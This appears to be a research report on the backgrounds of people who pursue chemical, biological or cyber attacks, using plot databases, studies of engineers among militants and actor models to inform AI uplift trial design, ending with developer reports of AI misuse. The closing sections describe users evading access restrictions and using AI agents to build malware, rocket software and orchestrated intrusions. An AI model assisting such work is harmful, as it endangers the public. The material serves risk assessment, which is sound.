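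In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician and two other men. The police alleged that the physician was preparing a toxin for an attack and was in touch with a handler linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch. No court had tested the accusation when police announced it. If it is true, his advanced education was only partly relevant, since a medical degree teaches what poisons do to the body but very little about how to make them.

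Of these eight efforts, only Aum's biological programme clearly failed for lack of skill. Informers, intelligence agencies, war or internal quarrels stopped most of the rest. But people who give up early because the work is too hard seldom become well-known cases, so these efforts don't show that skill rarely matters.

### What the databases add

Researchers have tried to count every case, because a few famous ones can't show what is typical. Carus's survey covers both terrorism and biocrime, which is the use of biological agents for money, revenge or other private ends. Righetti takes from it a count of 14 twentieth-century cases in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon. They acquired one in eight of those cases.

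Later databases are larger. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of 517 events between 1990 and 2017 in which non-state actors used or pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its successor holds 593 events up to 2024, and a companion database holds 541 named people. An earlier study, *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), examined 426 named people linked to chemical or biological plots. Binder's companion database incorporates the data from that study, so the two sets of figures below do not independently confirm each other.

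| Database | Named people | Education known | Some university, where known | Some postgraduate study, where known | Possible share with some university, everyone included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and colleagues | 426 | 74 | 73% | 45% | 13–95% |
| Binder | 541 | 148 | 71% | 36% | 19–92% |

Most of the people whose education is known had been to university, but education is known for only about a quarter of the people in the newer database. The last column therefore gives a wide range. Its lower figure assumes that nobody with an unknown education had been to university, and its upper figure assumes that all of them had. The true share is probably below 71 per cent, because news reports are more likely to mention that a suspect is a scientist than that he left school at sixteen.

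A university education doesn't necessarily provide relevant training, either. Among people in Binder's data whose field is known, medicine, including pharmacology, is the most common, and microbiology and chemical engineering are also prominent. Yet Binder concludes that the people in the databases generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Righetti examines a much narrower selection of 13 instances in which people pursued biological agents, and finds that about half seem to have had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. That share would change noticeably if two or three of these few cases were corrected.

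Binder counts 12 individuals whose plots each killed at least five victims, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Crude attacks can evidently kill many people without much expertise. A trial of whether AI enables someone to do skilled laboratory work would not measure that danger, and AI may make little difference to it.

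The databases also show how people divided the work. Ackerman and colleagues found that about half of the 426 took part in decisions, 59 per cent handled logistics and half carried out or were to carry out the attack. Only 20 per cent helped to produce the weapon, or 24 per cent counting only people whose involvement was reasonably certain. Many people filled more than one role. A laboratory trial therefore reproduces the job of about one plotter in five. In a group, the others don't need laboratory skills, and a group that lacks them can look for a specialist.

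Groups account for most of the plots. Binder attributes 64 per cent of the 593 events to formal organisations, 14 per cent to individuals and 8 per cent to small independent cells, with the rest unknown. Individuals make up a larger share of the database of named people, where 184 of the 541 acted alone, but 136 of those 184 were criminals, such as poisoners with a private grudge. Lone ideological terrorists, who feature heavily in discussions of AI misuse, are a small minority in both databases.

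Ackerman and colleagues also studied which organisations seek chemical weapons, comparing groups active between 1998 and 2007. They found no effect of group size, which surprised them because a larger group should find it easier to recruit people with the right skills. Alliances with other groups did raise the likelihood. The strongest predictor was how many people a group had killed in a year. At 100 deaths the estimated probability rose by about one percentage point, and at 1,000 deaths by 65 points. These estimates rest on only 59 positive cases, and very few groups had killed close to 1,000 people in a year. But they suggest that willingness to kill predicts which groups seek chemical weapons better than size does, and researchers can't select volunteers for willingness to kill.

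Among the groups that sought chemical weapons, those with a state sponsor were about 45 percentage points less likely to use or try to use them. Ackerman and colleagues think sponsors feared retaliation and held the groups back, but they call the result provisional. If it holds, some of the better-supported groups stopped for political reasons, and greater technical ability would not have changed the outcome.

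*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone terrorists, most of whom had nothing to do with chemical or biological weapons. It found no uniform profile. Many of the terrorists were socially isolated, but other people generally knew about their extremist beliefs and sometimes knew that they intended to act.

*The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of 2,108 people from the general population. The terrorists were less likely to have been to university and more likely to be unemployed, to have a criminal record or military experience, and to show poor self-control.

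Lone terrorists as a whole appear less educated than the public, even though engineers are unusually common in some extremist movements. The people known to have sought chemical or biological weapons appear more educated, at least where their schooling is recorded. Educated extremists may be drawn to weapons that seem to suit their abilities, or may simply get more attention from journalists. Either way, a developer worried about biological weapons shouldn't assume that the people who seek them resemble the typical lone terrorist.

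### Who is missing from the record

These databases consist mainly of people who carried out an attack or came to the attention of the police. Ackerman and colleagues report that the authorities eventually caught more than 75 per cent of identified perpetrators, but point out that this may not mean much, because perpetrators are often identified through their arrest. Someone who read about weapons for a month and lost interest would normally leave no trace.

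People who gave up are especially relevant to uplift, because some of them might have continued with better help. Binder knows of only 32 abandoned plots, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack instead. The cell behind the 2017 Islamic State plot in Sydney switched from a chemical attack to a bomb on an aircraft, then back to a chemical attack before police stopped it. Binder suspects that many people who carried out successful bombings or shootings had first considered a chemical or biological weapon, but nobody has demonstrated this.

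The authorities also don't publicise every case. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving one toxin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year set out to use it, which would be over thirty times the public rate. They may have seen confidential information or they may be mistaken, and outsiders can't check which.

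Differences in reporting between countries also distort the data. The United States accounts for 187 of the 541 named people, which Binder attributes mostly to its open courts and detailed crime reporting. China reported 24 events in 35 years, and a single group was responsible for 22 of them in 1998. Events in other years probably went unreported.

It isn't clear whether the record overstates or understates attackers' competence. Careless plotters are easier to catch, so arrests may overrepresent them, but a plot that produces a weapon is more likely to make the news than one that fails in private. Righetti calculates from the database that non-state actors obtained a weapon in 45 per cent of recorded attempts, and that lone individuals who pursued biological agents did so in 10 of 48 cases. Righetti thinks such figures are probably too high because failed attempts are less likely to be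 reported.

A skilled attack could also pass as an accident or a natural outbreak. Health officials initially blamed the Oregon food poisoning, now one of the best-documented biological attacks in history, on poor hygiene among restaurant staff. They learned that it was deliberate about a year later, and only because the commune's leaders fell out and Rajneesh publicly accused his former manager.

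Even a complete record would describe people who made their choices before capable AI models existed. Some extremists may have ruled out biological weapons because they seemed too difficult. Specialists have suggested to Righetti that Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to his victims for 17 years, might have pursued a virus if biology had been as accessible then as it is now. If AI makes such weapons look easier, the people who try to get them in future may differ from those in the databases. The people caught misusing AI so far may also differ from those in the databases.

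### How the volunteers compare

Undergraduates are a defensible choice of stand-in as far as education goes. R.I.S.E.'s founders were undergraduates, and most of the named plotters whose education is known had at least started university. Undergraduates differ more from plotters in age and experience. Ackerman and colleagues found that people became involved at an average age of 38, with a range from 14 to 75. That average is about fifteen years above that of Hong and colleagues' volunteers. Older people may have money, a professional licence, a private workshop or a job with access to dangerous materials, but they may also have studied chemistry longer ago.

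| Feature | People in the record | Typical student volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 38 on average | Early twenties |
| Education | Unknown for most; usually some university where known | Some university |
| Commonest relevant field | Medicine and pharmacology, where known | Varies with the study's entry rules |
| Working arrangement | About a third alone, the rest in cells or groups | Usually alone |
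| Role | One in five helped to produce the weapon | Performs the technical work |
| Resources | From household money to tens of millions of dollars | Whatever the researchers supply |

The entry rules that Gupta and colleagues and Reflection AI set for their novices exclude the people who stand out in the record. Aum's chemist, al-Qaeda's microbiologist and Ivins would not have qualified, and the Gujarat physician probably would not have either.

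Student samples are therefore likely to underestimate the success rate of organised groups, especially ones that can hire or recruit a specialist. They may overestimate the success rate of the many plotters who had no relevant education, since most student volunteers have at least learned how to study technical material. The record is much less useful for estimating uplift, because no one knows how the people in it would have performed with AI, and the evidence of how they performed without it is incomplete. For the untrained majority, uplift could be large if AI supplies what they lack, or close to zero if they can't act on good advice.

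Group membership also complicates the comparison. If a model mainly replaces a missing specialist, it should help most where there is none, as with a lone actor or a group like the Rajneeshees, who had a nurse but no microbiologist. A group that already has the specialist may still gain if the model saves that person time or catches mistakes. Anthropic's trial with three-person teams comes closer to this situation than any student trial, although its teams had far less money and time than Aum.

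### Which actors matter most

Weak actors are numerous and strong ones are rare, so it isn't obvious which pose the greater danger. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple mathematical model to compare them in *Who Should We Fear More*. The model represents a biological attack as a chain of separate steps, all of which an actor must complete. Each actor has a level of "power", which stands for skill, money and other resources.

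The model rests on two main assumptions. The number of actors falls steeply as power rises, following a power law, so there are very many weak actors and a few extremely powerful ones. The chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve, rising from near zero for the weakest actors to near certainty for the strongest. If an actor of power *x* completes each step with probability *s*(*x*), and there are *n* independent steps of equal difficulty, the chance of completing them all is *s*(*x*)ⁿ. Multiplying this by the number of actors at that level gives the expected number of successes.

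A hypothetical example shows why the number of steps matters so much. Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of completing each step, and a hundred strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among weak actors | Expected successes among strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |

Nearly all the danger comes from the weak actors when an attack takes two steps, and almost all of it comes from the strong ones when it takes six, even though the weak outnumber them ten thousand to one. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that a powerful actor would be the most likely source of an attack when the chain of steps is long, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. Montague (2023) summarises their argument as saying that weak actors, as a class, already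 represent most of the danger. That is true only when the chain is short, and Sandberg and Nelson's abstract puts the powerful actor first.

The steps need not be equally hard, and if they aren't, the model implies that the hardest step is the main limit on what an actor can do. If untrained people already pass one step half the time, perfect help with that step can at most double their overall success rate. If they pass another only once in a thousand attempts, raising that to one in two would multiply their success rate by 500. A trial that finds modest uplift on the hardest step may therefore be much more informative about the danger than one that finds large uplift on an easy step. Montague notes that Sandberg and Nelson warned that a single much harder step might overturn their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat.

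The model treats the steps as independent and allows only one attempt. In reality, someone who is good at one step is likely to be good at the next, and a failed actor can try again. The model also describes only who would succeed, not how many people at each level would want to try.

Righetti models attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, and includes how likely different people are to try. The estimates draw on past cases, a survey of specialists and forecasters, and a good deal of personal judgement. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money, compared with 20 million who have a science or engineering degree. But people in the first group are about 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try in any given year. Righetti therefore puts the yearly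 chance of an attack at 0.35 per cent from the first group and 0.1 per cent from the second. These figures are very uncertain, and the plausible range for the first group alone is 0.02 to 6 per cent.

Righetti then imagines that a trial finds that AI lets an extra ten in every hundred science graduates complete the laboratory work, and that AI also helps them plan. The graduates' success rate would rise from 1 to 11 per cent, and that of people with doctorates from 20 to 40 per cent. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates together gives the graduates roughly three times the contribution of people with doctorates, up from a third or less. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this reversal when the chain gets easier. The reversal is the best argument for running trials on people with modest training, even though they have rarely been the most dangerous in the past.

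Part of that reversal comes from Righetti's assumption that graduates would become twice as likely to try once the task looked more achievable. Without that doubling, they would still overtake people with doctorates, but by a much smaller margin. No uplift trial tests this assumption. Researchers tell volunteers to attempt a task and measure how many succeed, so a trial can't measure how many people would attempt it unprompted.

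Righetti acknowledges that the model also leaves out larger groups and states. Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since criticised AI companies for a similar gap. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they argue that the companies focus too heavily on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and terrorist groups. The historical record supports their point about groups. Formal organisations were behind nearly two-thirds of recorded events, and the successful ones could draw on specialists, colleagues and money that a student volunteer doesn't have.

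## Are technically trained people over-represented among terrorists?

Engineers are over-represented among the university-educated members of violent Islamist groups. Gambetta and Hertog (2009) were the first to count them systematically, in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, and later enlarged the data for a book, *Engineers of Jihad* (2016). They were able to determine the education of 284 people, about twice as many as are recorded in Binder's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plotters. But they studied people who joined violent groups of any kind, and few of them can have worked on such weapons.

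### How Gambetta and Hertog counted

Gambetta and Hertog listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, covering 30 nationalities and more than 20 groups. A book by Marc Sageman, a specialist on al-Qaeda, supplied 126 names, and another 81 people belonged to the Palestinian group Hamas. Other names came from lists of people involved in major attacks, studies of Egyptian militants and a Singaporean government document. They then searched libraries, websites and newspapers for each person's education. They accept that the list doesn't fully represent all militants, whose number nobody knows.

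Of the 284 people whose education is known, 196 had been to university, though some never finished. That is 69 per cent, compared with an enrolment rate of about 12 per cent in the Arab world in the 1980s. Among the 178 whose university subject is known, engineering was the most common with 78 people, followed by Islamic studies with 34. Only 14 had studied medicine and seven the sciences.

Engineers made up 43.8 per cent of the 178 militants whose subject of study was known. To judge whether that was unusual, Gambetta and Hertog collected enrolment figures for male students in twelve countries and weighted them to match the nationalities on their list. On average, 18.0 per cent of these students were studying engineering. If the militants had chosen their subjects as other male students did, about 32 of the 178 would have been engineers.

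The comparison is clearest as an odds ratio:

- Militants: 0.438 ÷ 0.562 = 0.78
- Male students: 0.180 ÷ 0.820 = 0.22
- Odds ratio: 0.78 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 3.5

If the list is a fair sample of militants, engineering students were about 3.5 times as likely as students of other subjects to become militants. The often-repeated claim that engineers are three to four times over-represented is based on this ratio. The list has only about 2.4 times the expected number of engineers, because the expected number was already fairly high.

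The book extended the list to 497 people, and the share of engineers hardly changed, at 93 of the 207 whose subject of study was known. *The Educational Contexts of Islamist Activism* (Ketchley and Biggs, 2017) quotes the book as finding engineers four times more numerous than expected relative to other graduates. *Engineers of Jihad* (Gambetta, 2019), a talk based on the book, put the figure at six times, using the same 93 engineers. The difference presumably comes from the figures for ordinary students, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but all the published versions are well above one.

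### Other regions and other ideologies

Gambetta and Hertog also looked at Islamist extremists in the West and at extremists who were not Islamists. The last column of the table gives a minimum share of engineers, because it divides the number of known engineers by the total number of people listed, including those who never went to university and those whose education is unknown.

| Sample | People listed | University-educated people compared | Engineers | Share of those compared | Minimum share of everyone |
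|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamists, Muslim world, 2009 | 404 | 178 | 78 | 44% | 19% |
| Islamists, Muslim world, enlarged | 497 | 207 | 93 | 45% | 19% |
| Islamists, West, 2009 | 265 | 22 | 13 | 59% | 5% |
| Islamists, West, enlarged | 346 | 71 | 32 | 45% | 9% |
| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 205 | 93 | 10 | 11% | 5% |
| Far right, Germany and Austria | 287 | 29 | 6 | 21% | 2% |
| Anarchists, several countries | 700 | 54 | 6 | 11% | 1% |

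The first Western sample was made up of people the authorities had linked to attacks or plots in the West up to the end of 2006. The 59 per cent share of engineers is a very rough estimate, because 13 out of 22 is compatible with a true share between about 39 and 77 per cent. The share fell to 45 per cent when Gambetta and Hertog found more degrees, which is almost the same as in the Muslim world. But far fewer of the Western extremists had been to university. In the 2009 data, only 33 of the 265 were known to have gone.

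Engineers were almost absent from far-left groups. Gambetta and Hertog found none among 17 university-educated members of West Germany's Red Army Faction, and one among 16 members of the Red Brigades and similar Italian groups. Members of such groups had usually studied law or the humanities. Left-wing groups in Iran and Turkey in the 1970s were notable exceptions and had many engineers.

There is less evidence about engineers on the far right, because few members of far-right groups had been to university. In 2009 Gambetta and Hertog concluded that engineers were clearly present there but not necessarily over-represented. After collecting more data for their book, they told Good Authority, a political science website, that engineers had a significant presence on the far right in Germany, Russia and the United States. But START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland,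 finds that American far-right offenders are less likely than other extremists to have been to college. "Terrorists are often engineers" is therefore a fair summary for educated Islamists but not for terrorists in general.

### Why engineers?

Gambetta and Hertog accept that an engineer who founds a group sometimes recruits friends from the same faculty, who then recruit theirs. They doubt that such accidents of recruitment explain the pattern, because engineers were common in groups that had grown up independently in North Africa, South-East Asia and the Palestinian territories.

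Gambetta and Hertog give more weight to blocked careers. In much of the Middle East, engineering is among the hardest subjects to enter and carries great prestige. From the 1970s, and especially after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, many graduates could not find the work they had been led to expect. Their resentment could have drawn them to radical movements. The best evidence for this comes from Saudi Arabia, where engineers could easily find good jobs. Gambetta and Hertog combined their own list with another researcher's and found only two engineers among 20 Saudi militants whose subject was known. At the rate in the full sample, there would have been about nine.

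Frustration can't fully explain why engineers are over-represented, however. Engineers in the West had better prospects, yet they were just as prominent among the few extremists there who had degrees. Doctors and scientists in the Middle East were frustrated too, but they tended to join peaceful movements. In the non-violent Islamist groups that Gambetta and Hertog examined, people with degrees in medicine, pharmacology or science outnumbered engineers by 88 to 59, while in the violent groups engineers outnumbered them by 78 to 23.

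Gambetta and Hertog therefore add personality as a second cause. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 per cent of male engineers were both conservative and religious, compared with 11 per cent of male social scientists. A survey covering 16 mostly Western countries showed a much weaker pattern. Engineers there were no more religious than other graduates and not significantly further to the right, although 13.9 per cent were both religious and right-wing, compared with the 9.4 per cent expected by chance. In their book, they use other surveys to argue that engineers are more easily disgusted, favour their own group more strongly and have a greater need for clear, final answers. They think radical Islamism and the far right appeal to people with these traits.

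The personality evidence is the weakest part of the argument, because it comes from surveys of ordinary engineers, and nobody tested the militants themselves. An average difference between millions of engineers and other graduates may reveal little about the tiny number who became violent.

The remaining explanation, that groups recruit engineers for their technical skills, is the most relevant to AI misuse. Gambetta and Hertog reject it. They found no evidence that groups chose recruits for their skills, and trust seemed to matter more. Many of Hamas's engineers were managers. Only 15 per cent of the engineers whose role Gambetta and Hertog could identify made bombs, and engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical work. They also point out that the Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA were effective without many graduates, and that a former soldier or a car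 mechanic may know as much about bomb-making as an engineer.

Some of Gambetta and Hertog's own evidence fits the skills explanation better than they allow. According to a British intelligence dossier they cite, extremist recruiters on university campuses were looking for people with technical qualifications, especially in engineering and computing. They take this as a sign that recruiters wanted a certain type of mind, but recruiters may have wanted these people for their technical skills.

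Islamic State took an interest in its recruits' skills. *Caliphates Global Workforce* (2016), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, analyses leaked forms on 4,173 people who joined the group, mostly in 2013 and 2014. An official wrote on one form that the recruit, who had a master's degree in chemical engineering, was important because of his experience in chemistry. An internal document from 2008 had blamed earlier failures partly on commanders who wasted their fighters' talents. The researchers call this interest in skills "talent scouting", but they could not tell whether the group had sought anyone out for his education before he arrived.

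Skills may therefore explain little about who joins a violent group and much more about how the group uses its members. Most of the people on these forms had few skills to offer. About 30 per cent of those who gave their education had studied beyond secondary school, and only 1 per cent had done postgraduate study. Their most common jobs were unskilled or low-skilled, and 71 people had worked in computing or another technical occupation. CTC did not classify the recruits by subject studied, so the forms can't confirm or refute the finding about engineers.

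### What critics dispute

Sageman, whose list had supplied almost a third of the names, argued that the sample was biased. In ASIS International's *Engineering Jihad?* (2009), he objected that it covered groups of interest to the West and left out Algerian and Moroccan ones, in which engineers were not over-represented. He said the Algerian movement was by far the largest. He also thought that militants arrested after 2003 were very different from earlier ones. Hertog replied that the later militants were less likely to have degrees, but that those who did were still mostly engineers. This answers the second objection but not the first. If Sageman is right about Algeria, the finding applies to many groups but not to violent Islamism as a whole.

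Missing information about the people on the list is unlikely to explain why engineers are over-represented. If none of the 18 people with an unknown subject had studied engineering, the odds ratio would fall from 3.5 to 3.0. If, in addition, all 120 people whose education is unknown had studied something else at university, it would be about 1.5. That second assumption is very pessimistic, since many of the 120 probably never went to university. The selection of people for the list is a larger source of uncertainty. Gambetta and Hertog acknowledge that low-ranking members were less likely to be reported, so the share who had been to university, 69 per cent, is probably higher than in the groups as a whole.

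Saman Fazeli's review of *Engineers of Jihad* in the *American Journal of Islam and Society* questions the book's comparison with the West. Gambetta and Hertog treated the scarcity of graduates among Western extremists as evidence for the blocked-careers explanation, because graduates in the West have better prospects. But they also reported that these extremists were about as educated as the Muslim communities they came from, which would mean there was no scarcity to explain. Fazeli's objection weakens the blocked-careers explanation but doesn't affect the finding that a high share of the extremists with degrees were engineers.

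Fazeli also doubts that a degree reveals much about personality in the Middle East, where family expectations and social class strongly influence what people study. Cherif (2016) adds that the surveys behind the personality argument were limited and that the researchers do not seem to have interviewed any militants. Benjamin Crace, in Reading Religion's review of *Engineers of Jihad*, complains that the book builds too much theory on one correlation and neglects religion. Gambetta and Hertog can answer that the same pattern appears across many countries and ideologies, which makes a coincidence unlikely but doesn't show that personality is the cause.

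Ketchley and Biggs provided the closest thing to a later test. They studied Egyptian students whom the security forces arrested after the 2013 coup, most of them supporters of the Muslim Brotherhood. They matched 1,352 arrested men to their faculties and compared them with all 582,549 male students in those faculties, a much better comparison group than Gambetta and Hertog had.

Engineering students were no more likely to be arrested than comparable students (a ratio of 1.01, p = 0.94) once Ketchley and Biggs took account of entry requirements and the type of university. Engineers were again over-represented in the raw figures. The police had arrested 273 of 75,044 engineering students, or 0.36 per cent, compared with 0.21 per cent of other students. Engineering faculties demand high grades and a school-leaving examination in science, and academically successful science students were more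 likely to be activists whether or not they studied engineering.

Their study isn't a direct replication, because the protests were overwhelmingly peaceful, but it exposes a gap in the original work, which didn't account for grades. Some of the excess of engineers among militants may be an excess of high achievers. High grades are very unlikely to explain all of it, though, because Egyptian medical faculties require grades at least as high as engineering faculties do, and Gambetta and Hertog found few doctors in violent groups. The finding that engineers are over-represented among educated Islamist militants is fairly secure, at least for the groups Gambetta and Hertog covered, but the reason for it remains uncertain.

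### Almost no engineers are terrorists

The share of terrorists who are engineers is a completely different quantity from the share of engineers who are terrorists. The formula that connects them is

*P*(militant | engineer) = *P*(engineer | militant) × *P*(militant) ÷ *P*(engineer),

where the vertical bar means "given that someone is". The first term on the right is 43.8 per cent among graduates. But the formula multiplies it by the share of all graduates who are militants, which is minute.

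CTC's forms give a rough idea of how few people travelled to fight in Syria and Iraq. They include about 2 of every million residents of Egypt and 58 of every million residents of Tunisia, the highest rate of any country. The forms cover around 15 per cent of the people thought to have travelled, so the full rates might be near 15 and 400 per million. The table applies these two rates, and one in between, to a hypothetical million male graduates, of whom 180,000 are engineers.

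| Militants per million graduates | Militants who are engineers | Engineers who are militants | Other graduates who are militants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 97,000 |
| 100 | 44 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 14,600 |
| 400 | 175 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,600 |

In every row, engineers are about 3.5 times as likely as other graduates to be militants, but at least 999 engineers in 1,000 are not militants. The rates are crude because they cover a single war and count women and children, so the true rate among male graduates could be several times higher. Even at ten times the Tunisian rate, about 99 engineers in 100 would not be militants.

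People easily confuse the share of a group's members who are engineers with the share of engineers who join the group. According to Gambetta's slides, engineers made up 69.4 per cent of the members with elite degrees in violent Islamist groups and 38.8 per cent in non-violent ones. Cherif's otherwise careful review presents these figures as the shares of engineers who "take up arms" and who "opt for non-violence". The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so they can't be two parts of the same group.

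Recruiting engineers for a human uplift study doesn't produce a sample of people who resemble terrorists in other ways. A volunteer with an engineering degree shares one characteristic with many educated militants but almost certainly lacks the intent that made them militants.

### What this means for choosing participants

Joining a violent group is also very different from seeking a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. The leaked Islamic State forms alone describe nearly eight times as many people as Binder's whole database. People who seek such weapons may have different training from people who join violent groups. Medicine was the most common field among the plotters whose field Binder could find. Among Gambetta and Hertog's militants, engineers outnumbered people who had studied medicine by more than five to one.

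An engineering degree also does not provide laboratory skill, since engineers may design bridges or electrical systems without ever handling living material. ASIS International mentions that Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers of 11 September 2001, had trained in architectural engineering, and that Ramzi Yousef, who planned the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, had a degree in electrical engineering. Either man could have counted as a novice in Hong and colleagues' trial, based on his laboratory experience. The chemist and the microbiologist who worked for Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had much more relevant training. Engineering can be more relevant to computer attacks, since some engineers program for a living.

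The 44 per cent figure covers only militants who had been to university, so researchers have no reason to fill 44 per cent of their study places with engineers. Among everyone on the lists, known engineers made up about 19 per cent in the Muslim world and 9 per cent in the West. Both figures could be too low, because some militants whose education is unknown may have been engineers, or too high, because the lists probably miss many low-ranking members.

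The evidence supports including some technically trained people. Hong and colleagues did so, as did Zhang and colleagues. Reflection AI excluded them, so its trial provides no evidence about engineers, who are a substantial minority in many of the groups on these lists.

Leaving engineers out of a trial could distort the success rate and the uplift differently. People used to following technical instructions and tracing faults would probably succeed more often than other novices, with or without AI. It is unclear whether they would also gain more from AI, and researchers would have to report their results separately to find out.

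## Who has been caught misusing AI?

Most people whom AI developers have publicly reported for serious misuse already had relevant experience. They include spies, career criminals, weapons engineers and working scientists. Developers can see some of what these people asked for, which a database of past plots can't show. But each company sees only its own users and reports only some of those it catches.

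The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda and weapons. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical.

### Scientists and weapons engineers

The people in all five biology cases were working scientists. In the first case, an unauthorised service gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute. Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks, and a third drafted an entire grant application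 on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The other two studied venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, mostly for medical purposes.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The same research could lead to a vaccine, a medicine or a weapon. Their secrecy is also ambiguous, because anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of toxins vague in official progress reports, which looks more suspicious but could reflect ordinary confidentiality rules.

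Even if the scientists were innocent, they might have been working for programmes meant to cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme may have much the same motives as a scientist who volunteers for a trial, since only the leadership intends harm.

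Anthropic also reports six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people who already had expertise and access to the hardware were developing software for weapons. Engineers in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of human programmers while working on a guided rocket. They test-fired one, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. A Russian team working on attack drones seems to have consisted of freelancers with ties to a university. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The other two cases involved a procurement manager in Moscow and an editor of defence briefings in China, who wanted help with paperwork and research.

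The Yemeni engineers understood rockets but had AI do much of the programming. An expert in one part of a project can need a lot of help with another, so a trial that tests experts only in their own field would miss this kind of uplift.

### Hackers

The people behind the computer attacks ranged from state operators to individuals. A Russian-speaking group, which public reporting links to the state espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data and demanded payment not to release it. In one attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

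A Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates studying computing and communications. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. A trial would have counted them both as students, but they had far more relevant experience than most students.

A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used Claude to target 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that intent now distinguishes state groups from smaller criminal ones better than sophistication does. The activist's case fits this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic doesn't establish what the activist could do before using AI. A beginner who relied on Claude for nearly everything might produce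 the same attack as an experienced hacker who used it mainly to save time.

Anthropic describes uplift as the additional harm that AI makes possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. These cases can't be used to measure uplift because nobody observed the attackers doing the same work without AI. The group's break-in took three hours with AI, but we don't know how long it would have taken without it.

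### What 832 banned accounts reveal

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a much larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned in that period, selected because investigators knew enough about them to match their activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

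The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that used AI to develop malware | 560 of 832 (67%) |
| Accounts that used AI to move between machines inside a network | 54 of 832 (6.5%) |
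| Average risk score, all accounts | 46.8 |
| Average risk score, the 54 accounts that moved between machines | 56.4 |
| Correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score | 0.28 |
| Correlation between number of techniques and risk score | 0.27 |

Skill was only weakly related to risk. The researchers removed skill from the risk score before calculating the correlation, so that they weren't partly comparing skill with itself. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

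Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. They use "orchestration" to mean building a system in which AI agents carry out many stages of an attack with little human help. Their main example is an espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The group scored the maximum of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The typical account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

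The evidence that skill matters little is stronger than the evidence that orchestration matters most. The researchers give no correlation for orchestration, as they do for skill, and rely heavily on this one group. The correlation with skill may also be weak partly because of how they chose the accounts. If people with very little skill rarely did enough to be included, the sample would understate how much skill matters among everyone who tries. Orchestration can also require skill, although attackers can now download much of the necessary software.

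If the conclusion is right, a volunteer's experience with AI agents could matter as much as hacking experience. Eighty per cent of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets an agent write and run programs. The participants in Aguirre and colleagues' trial used chatbots instead.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also saw more requests for help operating inside networks that attackers had already entered, so they think behaviour changed as well.

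### What other developers have found

OpenAI's published cases also feature many established operators. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) contains eight case studies: three on scams, four on covert influence campaigns and one on the online targeting of victims. None concerns biology. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), one user was associated with Chinese law enforcement and wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister.

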